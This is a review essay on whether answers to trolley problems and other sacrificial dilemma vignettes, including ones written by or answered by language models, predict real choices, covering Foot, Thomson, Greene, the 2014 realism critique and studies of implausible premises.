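# Do answers to moral dilemmas carry over to real choices? Trolley problems and vignettes written by language models

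## Sacrificial dilemmas, written vignettes and external validity

A sacrificial dilemma is a scenario in which harming one person, or a few, is the only way to spare a larger group. Philosophers wrote the best-known examples in the 1960s and 1970s, and since about 2000 psychologists have used such dilemmas to study how people make moral judgments. The dilemmas are usually presented as vignettes, which are short written scenarios followed by a question about what someone should do or would do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now write vignettes in bulk, and researchers put these to people and to other language models. No one's life depends on the answers, and psychologists and philosophers have argued for years about whether we can learn anything from them about choices with real victims.

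Two trolley problems dominate the field. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. In both cases, one person would die instead of five, yet most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of the push, as Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) noted in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. This brain-imaging study helped make both cases standard material in psychology.

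### Why philosophers wrote the cases

The trolley problem began as a case about a tram in Foot's (1967) essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot wanted to know whether the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers applied to abortion, was sound. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm that she foresees but does not aim at, even where it would be wrong to aim at that harm as a goal or as a means to one.

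Foot compared two stories in which one person's death would save five. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one man. In the second, a judge can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot expected her readers to say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man, but to recoil from framing and executing an innocent person. The doctrine of double effect accounts for the difference, because the judge's plan depends on the man's death and the driver's does not.

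She then tested the doctrine against a rival principle, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them. In one case, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom the staff cannot move. In the other, a doctor gives a scarce drug to five patients when one other patient needed all of it. Nobody aims at the one patient's death in either case, so the doctrine gives no reason to treat them differently. Foot thought that the cases surely do differ. The rival principle explains why, since the hospital would injure one patient to aid the others, while the doctor only chooses whom to aid. She concluded that intention plays a subsidiary part in such verdicts and that the distinction between injuring and aiding matters a great deal.

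Foot knew her stories were artificial. "In real life the certainties postulated by philosophers hardly ever exist," she wrote, and gave the example of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy and were rescued soon afterwards. But her argument depends on that certainty. If the man on the track might jump clear, a reader could approve of the driver because of that chance, and the verdict would not be evidence about intention.

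Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the puzzle in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), where she also introduced the footbridge case. According to Lillehammer in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, her main change was to replace the driver with a passenger who had not set the trolley in motion. The passenger would kill one person by acting but only let five die by doing nothing. In a 1985 paper, also called *The Trolley Problem*, she replaced the passenger with a bystander at a switch. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch. If she was right, killing one is not always worse than letting five die, and the principle she had presented as Foot's solution is false.

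On Thomson's own account, the bystander may turn the trolley because he meets two conditions. He makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and he does so by means that do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights. In the footbridge case, a person who shoves the man off the bridge meets the first condition but not the second, since shoving someone infringes that person's rights even if it does no harm. Thomson also considered a simpler explanation, that shoving the man is wrong because it uses him as a means, but rejected it because of another variant. The side track in this variant loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the man standing on it keeps the trolley from reaching them. Turning the trolley now uses the man as a means, but Thomson still thought that the bystander may do it.

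Thomson reported that everyone she had asked about the footbridge case said that pushing is not permissible. Her argument required only readers who shared that verdict, so she did not need to sample the public. Lillehammer recounts that she later came to deny that the bystander may throw the switch. That reopened the dispute with Foot, but it would be odd to treat it as evidence of how Thomson would behave beside a real railway line.

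### From thought experiment to laboratory stimulus

Philosophers had asked what could justify treating the two cases differently. Greene and colleagues instead asked how people manage to do so when a satisfying justification is so hard to find. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death stirs more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch.

To test this, they assembled 60 dilemmas, some moral and some not (such as whether to take a bus or a train). Two coders sorted the moral ones into "personal" dilemmas, which resembled the footbridge case, and "impersonal" ones, which resembled the switch case. The impersonal group also included keeping the money from a lost wallet, so not all the moral dilemmas were sacrificial. In each of two experiments, nine people lay in a scanner and judged each proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Brain areas that earlier studies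 had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. In the second experiment, which also recorded response times, people who called a personal action appropriate took longer to answer than people who called it inappropriate. The researchers had predicted this delay because they thought anyone who approves of the push must first overcome an emotional reaction.

Nine people is a small group, and the team called its split between personal and impersonal dilemmas a "first cut". It also said that its conclusion described how people reach moral judgments, not which judgments are correct. The study did not compare the participants' answers with what they would do if lives were at stake.

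Trolley problems quickly became common in research. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted at least 136 papers between 2000 and 2012 that explicitly discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported original studies using them as stimuli. They searched mainly psychology books and journals and left out work on normative ethics, so the whole literature was larger. The attractions they list include a method shared with philosophy and the ease of changing one detail of a story while holding the rest fixed. They are also the best-known critics of using trolley problems in research, and they doubt that such amusing and implausible stories can support a general theory of moral judgment.

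Psychologists also introduced two labels that can mislead. The utilitarian choice, which some papers call "consequentialist", is the option with less total harm, so hitting the switch and pushing the stranger are both utilitarian. The deontological choice is to refuse to inflict the harm even though more people suffer. Both labels describe the option, not the motive, so a respondent who would push the stranger may have no sympathy with utilitarianism as a moral theory. In Lillehammer's collection, Guy Kahane and Jim Everett argue that some of the answers psychologists call utilitarian are only tenuously related to what philosophers mean by the word.

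### External validity and three kinds of realism

External validity is how far a study's result holds for people, materials and situations outside the study. In an invented example, researchers tell 100 students about a manager who can save five jobs at a small firm only by dismissing one clerk, who has done nothing wrong. They ask whether the manager should dismiss her, and 60 students say yes. This result has high external validity if a similar result appears among working managers, in differently worded stories about dismissals, and in offices where a real clerk is about to lose her job.

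Bauman and colleagues use a threefold division of realism that comes from earlier work in social psychology:

- *Experimental realism* is how far a study engages participants and is taken seriously by them. It is high if the students weigh the clerk's job against the other five, and low if they click through the page or find the story funny.
- *Mundane realism* is how far the events in a study resemble what participants meet in daily life. Here the clerk's story does poorly with students, few of whom have ever dismissed anyone, and much better with managers.
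- *Psychological realism* is how far a study sets off the same mental processes as the real situation. A manager who must dismiss a clerk may dread the conversation, or worry about who will blame her. The written story has psychological realism to the extent that it sets off those same processes.

A study can have one kind of realism without the others. If the clerk's dismissal became an expulsion through a space station's airlock in an absorbing game, the players may take every decision seriously even though they will never face anything like it in life. Researchers would still have to test whether the players think as a manager does, since they couldn't infer this from how exciting the game is or how strange its setting is. Bauman and colleagues accept that researchers can sometimes do without experimental and mundane realism, for instance when they want to know whether an effect can occur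 at all rather than how often it does. They make no such exception for psychological realism, because a study that doesn't engage the mental process in question is not a study of that process.

External validity is whether a study's result holds in other situations, which is different from whether the study itself is realistic. Realism gives some reason to expect the result to hold elsewhere, but finding out requires studying those other situations.

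### Two ways in which an answer can match a choice

Suppose 100 managers answer the vignette about the clerk, and each later faces the same kind of decision in her own firm. The later decision is a consequential choice, meaning one that the person believes will have the stated effects on real victims or real money. We can compare the answers with the decisions in two different ways.

A level shift is a difference between the share of people choosing an option on paper and the share choosing it for real. Rank-order prediction holds if individuals who favour the option more on paper are also more likely to choose it for real. The table uses invented figures for 100 managers from firms in each of two countries.

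| | Would dismiss, on paper | Did dismiss | Did dismiss, among those who said yes on paper | Did dismiss, among those who said no on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Country B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

In country A there is a large level shift, from 60 per cent to 35 per cent, so a forecast of the number of dismissals based on the vignette would be badly wrong. Rank-order prediction still holds, since a manager who said yes on paper was four times as likely to dismiss the clerk as one who said no. In country B there is no level shift, but the answers do not help predict which managers will dismiss the clerk, because those who said yes and those who said no dismissed the clerk equally often. A researcher who compared only the totals would miss this and think the vignette excellent.

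So the claim that "hypothetical choices do not predict real ones" is incomplete unless its author specifies which comparison failed. The two comparisons also require different data. To measure a level shift, researchers can give the vignette to one random group and the real choice to another. To measure rank-order prediction, they need both responses from the same person, and the first response may affect the second. For example, a manager may remember what she said and want to be consistent. A forecaster can correct for a level shift if it is stable, but correcting the totals would not help in country B.

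### Machine-written vignettes and who answers them

A machine-written vignette is one whose text a language model produced, whether or not people edited it. A researcher might ask a model for 500 stories like the clerk's, varying the trade, the number of jobs and the grounds for dismissal. The model that writes the stories is the generator. The person or model that answers a story is the respondent, regardless of who wrote it, so a model can be the respondent to a human-written story such as Foot's tram case.

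In the first of two distinct settings, people answer machine-written vignettes. The three kinds of realism apply to these just as they do to vignettes by human authors, and the issue is whether being written by a machine makes them more or less like the choices they represent.

In the second setting, models answer the vignettes. The counterpart of a real choice is an action, such as sending the clerk her notice when the model runs a firm's personnel software. A level shift would be a difference between how often the model picks dismissal in a vignette and how often it sends the notice when it controls the software. Rank-order prediction would hold if, across models, those that favour dismissal more in vignettes also send more notices. Mundane realism can also apply to models, as resemblance to the inputs they receive in ordinary use. Experimental realism is harder to apply, because it is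 unclear what it would mean for a model to take a study seriously. The closest thing researchers can look for is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its input is a test rather than ordinary use.

### Three claims that an answer might support

A researcher with a stack of answers, from people or from models, may want to draw any of these conclusions:

1. The respondent can see a moral distinction.
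2. The respondent judges a certain option to be right.
3. The respondent would take that option.

The first claim needs at least two vignettes. In one, the manager might save five jobs by closing the clerk's department, and in the other by inventing a misconduct charge to get rid of the clerk. A respondent who accepts the closure but rejects the false charge is responding to some difference between the stories, and the researcher can identify it if she changed only one feature. Foot and Thomson used their cases this way, which did not require the events to be real.

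The second claim depends a good deal on how the question is worded. Thomson asked whether it is permissible to turn the trolley, and noted that some people who say yes also think morality requires it, while others deny this. Someone can therefore consistently hold that turning the trolley is permissible but not required. Greene and colleagues asked whether an action was "appropriate", which could mean permissible or required. The claim also depends on respondents being sincere, since they may give the answer that looks best.

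The third claim is the hardest to establish, because people do not always act on their moral judgments. A manager may believe that she should dismiss a clerk but find that she cannot do it, or she may think the dismissal wrong but sign the letter because her own boss is waiting. Asking "would you?" instead of "should you?" does not solve this problem, because the answer is the respondent's prediction of its own conduct, and checking that prediction requires a record of what the respondent went on to do.

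## The 2014 critique: laughter, disbelief and missing social consequences

Bauman and colleagues had seen in their own teaching that students laugh at trolley problems, especially the footbridge case. The students also scoffed at the idea that one man's body could stop a trolley, and nobody shunned or seriously rebuked a classmate who would push him. The team drew three objections to sacrificial dilemmas from these observations: they are amusing (a problem of experimental realism), they are hard to believe (mundane realism), and they lack the social consequences of other moral disagreements (psychological realism). The team illustrated each objection with a small study.

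### Laughing at a death

Philosophers put the jokes in on purpose. In her 1967 essay, Foot imagined cavers trapped behind a fat man who was stuck, and had them protest that they did not want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She added at the end that she meant no offence by the levity. A joke like this doesn't harm a philosopher's argument and may help the reader through it. But in an experiment, it may change the reader's reaction, which is what the researcher is measuring.

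Two of the four critics, Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren, had already studied a kind of humour that they attribute to benign violations. A benign violation is a wrong that seems harmless to someone, perhaps because it is ridiculous or could never happen. If that is why people laugh at the footbridge case, a participant who laughs has partly stopped treating the stranger's death as a death, and we learn less from her answer about how she judges killing. *Smiling at moral misbehaviors* (Franchin, 2023) describes the support for this theory from studies of facial expressions as preliminary.

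Bauman and colleagues add that humour may change how people decide, even if they accept the story. They cite research in which people gave less to charity after seeing pictures of happy children than after seeing pictures of sad ones, and in which people in a good mood glossed over unpleasant information to preserve that mood. An amused participant might likewise pay less attention to the person who dies. McGraw wrote on his website that amusing material is a poor choice for studying what makes things wrong.

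To test whether people also find the dilemmas funny in an experiment, the team gave each of 84 psychology undergraduates either the switch case or the footbridge case. The students rated how funny and how amusing the story was, and how much it made them laugh, on a scale from 0 ("no") through 1 ("a little") to 5 ("a lot"). Of those who read the footbridge case, 63 per cent found at least a little humour in it, compared with 33 per cent for the switch case. The average humour scores were 2.1 for the footbridge case and 1.0 for the switch case.

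The paper reports these results a little carelessly. The percentages are for students who laughed in the main text, but for students who found the story humorous in the appendix. The test statistic for the average scores (F = 7.13) is about half what the published means and standard deviations imply, if the groups were of similar size. The difference is statistically significant with either value, so the footbridge case is probably the funnier of the two.

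It is less clear that the students had disengaged. The scale had one option for no and five for yes, which may have encouraged mild agreement, and the average was only 2.1 out of 5. The students also rated pushing the man as much more wrong than hitting the switch (3.3 against 1.4 on the same scale), so their amusement did not stop them from drawing the usual distinction. To support the objection, the researchers would have to show that students who laughed judged the cases differently from those who didn't, but they did not report this comparison. The two stories also differ in more than one way, so we can't tell from the study which feature of the footbridge case is funny. A 2012 abstract of the paper made a similar complaint about trolley research in general.

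Experiments in which participants see comedy before the dilemma provide better evidence that amusement changes answers. Brigaud and Blanc (2021), in *When Dark Humor and Moral Judgment Meet in Sacrificial Dilemmas*, describe two earlier studies in which inoffensive comedy made participants more willing to approve of the push. Good mood alone does not seem to explain this, because in one of the studies, participants who felt uplifted by someone else's virtue, which is also a pleasant feeling, became less willing to approve.

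Brigaud and Blanc then compared dark jokes with harmless ones. They had 136 female students in France read six jokes of one kind and then judge four dilemmas. In two of the dilemmas, including the footbridge case, killing would save only other people. In the other two, it would also save the killer, as when a passenger throws someone out of an overloaded lifeboat. Dark jokes led to more utilitarian choices than harmless jokes when the killer would also be saved, but made no significant difference when only others would benefit. Every group read jokes, so the experiment cannot show how much either kind changed answers compared with reading none.

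These experiments support the worry that humour can interfere with moral judgment. But where humour has an effect, it makes people more willing to kill one person to save several. Participants find the footbridge case funnier than the switch case yet approve of it less, so amusement can't be why they reject the push. If amusement affects their answers at all, it probably makes them object less than more sober readers would.

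Participants also find the dilemmas unpleasant. Brigaud and Blanc asked their students how happy they felt on a nine-point scale, and the average rose from 5.4 to 6.1 after the jokes, then fell to 4.2 after the dilemmas. The instructions had warned that the situations were serious and possibly unpleasant, which may account for part of the fall. But *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (Körner and Deutsch, 2022) also reports negative feelings among participants. In that study, 545 German-speaking participants, mostly students, and 244 online workers in the United States each rated some of a large set of dilemmas. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the average feeling while judging the footbridge case was 2.3 in the German-speaking sample and 3.1 in the American one. The critics call trolley problems "amusing rather than sobering", but a reader can find the footbridge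 case amusing and still dislike having to decide whether the stranger dies.

### How unrealistic people find the cases

In their second study, Bauman and colleagues recruited 223 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read five scenarios and rated four statements about each, such as "This scenario is realistic" and "This would never happen in real life" (scored in reverse). On a seven-point scale, the average realism rating was 3.5 for the footbridge case and 3.9 for the switch case.

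The Heinz dilemma, which dominated research on moral reasoning for almost two decades before trolley problems, scored 4.8. In it, a husband must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug that might save his dying wife. The remaining scenarios were about whether two men in a committed relationship should be able to marry (6.4) and whether a 19-year-old woman who cannot support herself should be able to have an abortion (6.5).

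The large gap between trolley problems and these last two scenarios overstates how far-fetched trolley problems are, because marriage and abortion are policy questions here. Nobody has to act within seconds, and the reader needs only to know that such couples and pregnancies exist. A realistic emergency would probably score lower too, since emergencies are rare. The Heinz dilemma is a closer comparison, and the gap there is about one point, although stealing a drug is still very different from killing someone. The absolute scores are also less damning than the contrast. The middle of the scale is 4, and participants rated the switch case almost exactly there and the footbridge case half a point lower.

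Körner and Deutsch made a better comparison. They wrote 38 dilemmas based on historical events, 16 of which ask whether to kill someone to save more lives. In one, the head of the French biomedicine agency in 2007 must decide whether test hospitals should adopt a new criterion of death. The change would provide many more organs for transplant, but a few patients who could have been revived would die. Participants rated these alongside the usual dilemmas on four statements, three of them nearly the same as in the 2014 study. The table shows the average scores out of 7.

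| Sample | Footbridge case | Switch case | Comparison scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauman and colleagues, 223 online workers | 3.5 | 3.9 | Heinz dilemma 4.8; marriage 6.4; abortion 6.5 |
| Körner and Deutsch, 545 German-speaking participants | 3.08 | 3.96 | Historical killing dilemmas 5.00 |
| Körner and Deutsch, 244 American online workers | 3.73 | 4.05 | Historical killing dilemmas 4.86 |

The ratings of the two trolley problems agree well across the three samples, so this part of the critique has held up. The historical dilemmas show that a story can present the same choice, between killing and letting more people die, and seem about one to two points more realistic. Some of that difference may come from the presentation, because the historical texts were longer and gave places and dates, and participants knew that some of the events had really happened.

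Bauman and colleagues extend their concern from trolley problems to sacrificial dilemmas in general, but later ratings give this broader claim less support. Of the standard dilemmas that Körner and Deutsch tested, the footbridge case had the lowest realism score in both samples. The lifeboat dilemma scored 4.6 and 4.7, not far below the historical cases. The footbridge case, the most famous sacrificial dilemma, is therefore unusually unrealistic, and researchers will have to measure the realism of other dilemmas separately.

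Finding a story absurd did not always stop people from taking it seriously. The American participants rated the footbridge case 5.2 out of 7 for absurdity, but they also gave 4.7 to the statement that it was easy to take the scenario and the decision seriously. For the historical killing dilemmas, the average on that statement was 5.5. Bauman and colleagues point out that participants may not like to tell researchers that their study is absurd, so these scores may be too favorable. The realism ratings alone can't show whether disbelief changes people's answers to the dilemmas.

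### Who would mind if you pushed him?

The third objection is the most fundamental, because it concerns the mental processes the dilemmas are meant to trigger. People usually take moral disagreement more seriously than a difference in taste. Earlier research had found that they feel uncomfortable having friends, partners, neighbours or colleagues who reject their moral beliefs. Bauman and colleagues saw no such discomfort when their students discussed trolley problems. The students were curious about classmates who would push the man and showed no sign of repulsion.

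The team tested this with 48 people from Mechanical Turk, who read both trolley problems and said what the person in each should do. They then rated how closely their answer related to their core moral values, the researchers' measure of moral conviction. Next, they said how comfortable they would be with someone of the opposite opinion in each of ten roles, including flatmate, doctor, close friend and teacher of their children. Last, they rated how realistic and how funny each scenario was.

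On average, people with stronger convictions were not significantly less comfortable with those who disagreed. But among participants who found the scenarios more realistic, scoring one standard deviation above the average on realism, stronger conviction went with less comfort in both cases. The researchers concluded that the scenarios don't produce a normal social reaction because most people don't find them realistic.

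There is an obvious rival explanation. Trolley problems are hard, and someone can feel strongly about her answer while accepting that a decent person might give the other one. Bauman and colleagues reply that if the difficulty of the choice made people tolerant, it should have made everyone tolerant, including those who found the scenario realistic. This is a good reply, but it depends entirely on the difference between participants with high and low realism scores, and the evidence for that difference is thin:

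- For the switch case, the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The footbridge result was stronger (p = 0.003), but it came from the same 48 people.
- If the realism scores were roughly bell-shaped, only seven or eight participants scored as high as the point at which the researchers report the link.
- The failure to find a link on average is weak evidence that none exists. With 48 people, the odds of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 are only slightly better than even.
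- Two of the five items in the realism score were "This scenario is funny" and "This scenario is humorous", presumably scored in reverse. A low score could therefore mean that someone found the story implausible, or merely that she found it funny.
- Participants rated realism last. Someone who had just said that she would not want her children taught by a person who disagrees with her may have been inclined to call the scenario realistic to justify her answer.

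The researchers also did not ask these participants about a comparison issue such as abortion, so they had to rely on earlier studies to show how people normally react. A convincing version would need several hundred participants, a realism score without the humour items, and a realistic dilemma with the same trade-off. *Trolleys, triage and Covid-19* (Kneer and Hannikainen, 2021) cites the 2014 result as evidence that trolley problems may not provoke the usual moral reactions, but a sample of 48 people is too small to justify much confidence in it. The idea remains plausible and fits the classroom observations, though students may also be polite to classmates they privately think are monstrous.

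### Participants who already know the story

Trolley problems are often too familiar to give researchers the fresh, unrehearsed judgments that might justify their strangeness. In a note to their paper, Bauman and colleagues report that they presented the switch and footbridge cases to 70 psychology undergraduates whose instructors had not discussed them and whose subject pool had not used them before. Even so, 64 per cent recognised the switch case and 39 per cent the footbridge case. Among 84 people in a marketing subject pool at the same university, the figures were 64 and 52 per cent.

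People who take part in many studies are especially likely to know the dilemma already. The same note cites a 2013 survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which 30 per cent of all workers knew the switch case, compared with 85 per cent of the most active one per cent. A worker who has answered the question several times may be repeating an old answer, perhaps one she settled on after reading about the problem. Her answer could still be sincere, but it is not the unrehearsed reaction that the defence relies on.

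Familiarity also complicates the critics' own studies, since they recruited participants for two of the three on Mechanical Turk. Körner and Deutsch suspect that repeated exposure makes dilemmas seem less absurd. That would help explain why their American online workers rated the standard dilemmas as more realistic than their German-speaking participants did. If so, the 2014 ratings may understate how strange the trolley problems look to a newcomer. The effect on social distance is harder to guess, though a worker who has seen the footbridge case many times may be used to the idea that people disagree about it.

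### Keeping the trade-off and changing the setting

Despite their 2014 paper's reputation for rejecting sacrificial dilemmas, Bauman and colleagues call them a legitimate source of data, provided that researchers recognise their limits and do not rely on them exclusively. They object to settings so fanciful that participants may get caught up in the details or reject the premises, not to asking people to weigh one life against several or to comparing harm as a means with harm as a side effect. They used the marriage and abortion scenarios only as reference points, and they do not recommend a return to the Heinz dilemma.

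They also did not claim to show that people would act differently from how they answered. None of the three studies included a choice with real consequences, so none can reveal a level shift or test rank-order prediction. The studies do give a reason to suspect that the judgments themselves may be unusual.

The paper's warning about relying on one kind of stimulus would apply even to a stimulus much better than the trolley problem. Bauman and colleagues give the example of early memory research, in which people memorised nonsense syllables such as "fip" and "jid". Researchers learned how such memories decay over time, but the meaningless material kept them from seeing how much context and content matter to memory. Moral psychologists who use only trolley problems could similarly miss something that more trolley studies would not reveal.

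The critics suggested studying decisions that some people really face. Chicago Booth (2014) quotes Bauman recommending studies of managers who must choose whom to lay off and doctors who must decide which patients get scarce treatment. The paper adds engineers who weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and wildlife managers who may have to harm one population to protect another species. Besides more believable vignettes, it calls for fieldwork and laboratory studies of behaviour.

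In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Kneer and Hannikainen tested the medical version by asking 906 people in the United States about a hospital with too little oxygen. Some read about a tank on its way to one patient, which someone could redirect to save five patients elsewhere, and 87 per cent said that it should go to the five. Others read that the tank was already keeping the one patient alive, and only 60 per cent said that someone should disconnect it to save the five. The same number of lives was at stake in both cases, so this kind of moral distinction is not confined to far-fetched stories.

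In a later experiment, Kneer and Hannikainen also found more support for the utilitarian choice in these medical dilemmas than in non-medical ones with the same structure, and they attribute the difference to realism. The result fits the critics' view that the setting matters, but moving a story into a hospital also changes what people expect of the person choosing. Many people expect doctors, unlike a stranger on a footbridge, to ration treatment when there is not enough for everyone.

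## How implausible premises change people's answers

In the footbridge case, readers have to accept that a stranger's body will stop the trolley and that the five will certainly die unless someone pushes him. People who doubt this might well answer differently from those who accept it, even if they share the same moral principles. A reader who expects the push to fail is deciding whether to kill a man for a small chance of saving five others, while the researcher meant to ask about killing him to save five for certain.

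### Counting expected deaths

Suppose a reader cares only about how many people die. Her answer then depends on three beliefs:

- *r* is the chance that the five die if nobody intervenes.
- *q* is the chance that intervening saves them, if they would otherwise have died.
- *d* is the chance that the one dies if she intervenes. (Assume he is safe if she doesn't.)

If she does nothing, she expects 5r deaths. If she intervenes, the five still die with probability r(1 − q), and the one dies with probability d, so she expects 5r(1 − q) + d deaths. The difference is 5rq − d. Intervening therefore lowers expected deaths only if 5rq exceeds d.

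In the story as written, all three chances are 1, so she compares five deaths with one. But suppose she thinks the workmen have a 20 per cent chance of jumping clear (r = 0.8), the stranger's body has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping a trolley (q = 0.2), and he will certainly die (d = 1). Doing nothing would then lead to 4.0 expected deaths and pushing to 3.2 + 1 = 4.2, so she refuses. The researcher records a deontological choice, but she doesn't object to killing one person to save five, and would have pushed if she had believed the story.

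This reversal requires a lot of doubt. With r = 0.8 and d = 1, she should still push if q is above 0.25. A reader who gives the push a 50% chance of working expects it to save one life on balance. Doubt can also favour intervening, because a reader who thinks the stranger might survive has a lower d.

A respondent may also think of something better than either option. If she thinks a shouted warning has a 50 per cent chance of saving the four men, shouting would lead to 2.0 expected deaths. Pushing the stranger with the same chance of success would lead to 3.0, because the stranger dies as well. She would then say no to the push, even though it leads to fewer expected deaths than doing nothing, which is the only alternative in the story.

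### What readers believe will happen

People seem to replace the stated facts with their own estimates. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) found this in seven studies with 968 people, even when participants were told explicitly that an action would have a particular result. They add in their conference summary, *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions*, that these estimates influenced moral judgments.

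Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, give enough detail to do the calculation with real numbers. They wrote two dilemmas that differ roughly as the switch and footbridge cases do. In the car dilemma, the participant is driving a truck near a cliff when a car with five passengers stops in front of it, and the only way to avoid knocking the car over the edge is to swerve and hit a bystander. In the hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man off a cliff. Participants said which action was morally better and estimated the chance of each outcome.

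In the first study, of 112 people, 82 per cent chose to kill the one person in the car dilemma and 47 per cent in the hostage dilemma. The second study had 401 participants, and its text stated plainly who would die under each option and who would not. Shou and Song did not calculate expected deaths, but we can calculate them from the average beliefs that their statistical model implies for the second study.

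| | Car dilemma | Hostage dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the five die if the participant does nothing | 74% | 68% |
| Believed chance that the five survive if the participant kills the one | 74% | 40% |
| Believed chance that the one dies if the participant chooses to kill him | 80% | 86% |
| Expected deaths from doing nothing, counting only the five | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Expected deaths from killing the one | 2.1 | 3.9 |
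| Share who chose killing, where only two options were on offer | 73% | 41% |

Based on these averages, someone who wanted only to minimize deaths would turn the truck but not push James, and most participants made the same choices. Many of them may not have trusted the gangster to keep his word. Someone could therefore refuse to push James without objecting to sacrificing one person for five.

The numbers are too rough to settle the matter, though. Participants gave James only a 40 per cent chance of surviving if nobody pushed him, presumably because an armed gangster was nearby. If we count that danger, doing nothing in the hostage dilemma leads to 4.0 expected deaths, and the two options are almost equal. Participants also gave the bystander in the car dilemma only a 62 per cent chance of surviving if the truck did not turn, although nothing in the story threatened him and the text said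 he would not die. Some of them may have read carelessly, so the contrast between the two dilemmas is more reliable than any single percentage.

People may also adjust their estimates to justify a choice they have already made. To check this, Shou and Song had some participants in the second study estimate the chances before choosing. They gave another group a third option in which nobody died, such as negotiating with the gangster until the police arrived. About nine in ten of that group took it, so they had little reason to defend killing or refusing to kill. The estimates were similar in all three groups, which is good evidence that people did not make them just to justify their choices.

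Participants who thought that killing the one would probably save the five were more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.38). After the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the difference between the two dilemmas was still statistically significant in the first study but not in the second, so beliefs may explain much of the difference but not all of it.

### Screening out disbelief

Researchers can ask participants to accept the story and then exclude those who say they couldn't. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) did this in *Pushing Moral Buttons* with people recruited in public places in New York and Boston. The instructions acknowledged that the dilemmas might not be realistic and asked participants to "suspend disbelief". In the first experiment, 31 of 664 people (5 per cent) said they were unable or unwilling to do so. In a later one, the researchers excluded 44 people (about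 11 per cent) and kept 366, but some of the 44 were excluded because they were confused, so the share who didn't suspend disbelief is unknown.

The researchers screened out participants who openly rejected the premises, but suspected that many of those who remained had changed the story without realising it. After each participant had judged the dilemma, the researchers therefore asked how likely it was that the real result would be as described, worse or better. In both experiments, the remaining participants who expected worse results found the action less acceptable.

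Disbelief did not fully explain participants' answers. The first experiment included several versions of the footbridge case, including one in which a bystander pushes a workman off the bridge with a pole and another in which he uses a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. The workman's body has to stop the trolley in both versions, so a reader who doubts that it can should doubt both plans. Participants still found the push less acceptable, even after the researchers adjusted for what participants expected to happen. People seem to object to the use of muscular force on the victim.

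Greene and colleagues noted that participants may have invented their expectations afterwards to justify their judgments, and that a correlation between the two doesn't show which caused the other. Shou and Song's later check on the order of questions helps with the first problem but not the second. A person who hates the thought of pushing anyone might also be quick to assume that pushing won't work, even before she is asked to choose.

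### Readers who do more than count

The expected-deaths calculation is also too simple to model most people's answers. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked 1,019 online participants about Harry, who can save two people for certain by raising the risk of death for each of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. The plan adds one expected death and saves two people, whatever the bystanders' initial risk. Participants rated their confidence that Harry should carry it out from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

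The average was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0 to 25 per cent, but −0.55 when it rose from 75 to 100 per cent. A reader who only counted deaths would give the same answer to both. Participants seem to have minded taking away the bystanders' last chance of survival. In other versions, Harry's action was certain to kill one bystander and lowered the risk to eight people by 25 percentage points. The starting level of that risk made no significant difference.

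An earlier conference abstract by members of the same team, *Ratio and Probability in Moral Judgment* (2019), concluded that people are "non-consequentialists who are sensitive to expected value". Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* studied choices between a higher chance of saving fewer people and a lower chance of saving more, and found that people varied considerably in how much risk they would accept.

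The calculation therefore shows that doubt alone can lead someone to refuse, but it doesn't show which refusals came from doubt alone. At q = 0.5, the push would lower expected deaths, but a cautious person may still reject it because she would be exchanging a certain killing for an uncertain rescue. This objection is moral, but it also depends on her doubt. To find out how much doubt contributes, researchers have to vary how plausible the story is and see whether the answers change.

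### Experiments that vary plausibility

Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019), in *When skeptical, stick with the norm*, ran two experiments with 417 participants in total. They wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each dilemma, with the same actions and stated consequences. The implausible versions led to more deontological judgments. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers varied the plausibility themselves.

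They suggested two explanations. The first is the cost–benefit calculation above, in which a doubtful rescue is worth less. The second is a process like reactance, the urge to push back when someone restricts your freedom. If a reader can easily think of other things to try but is told she must either kill a man or let five people die, she may resent the restriction and reject the killing. In either case, her refusal would be partly a response to how the dilemma was written, which makes it weaker evidence of her view of killing.

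The researchers recommend using only plausible dilemmas, and they warn that differences in plausibility can distort comparisons between versions of a dilemma. For example, it is easier to believe that a switch will divert a trolley than that a body will stop one, so the switch and footbridge cases differ in the plausibility of the plan as well as the means of killing.

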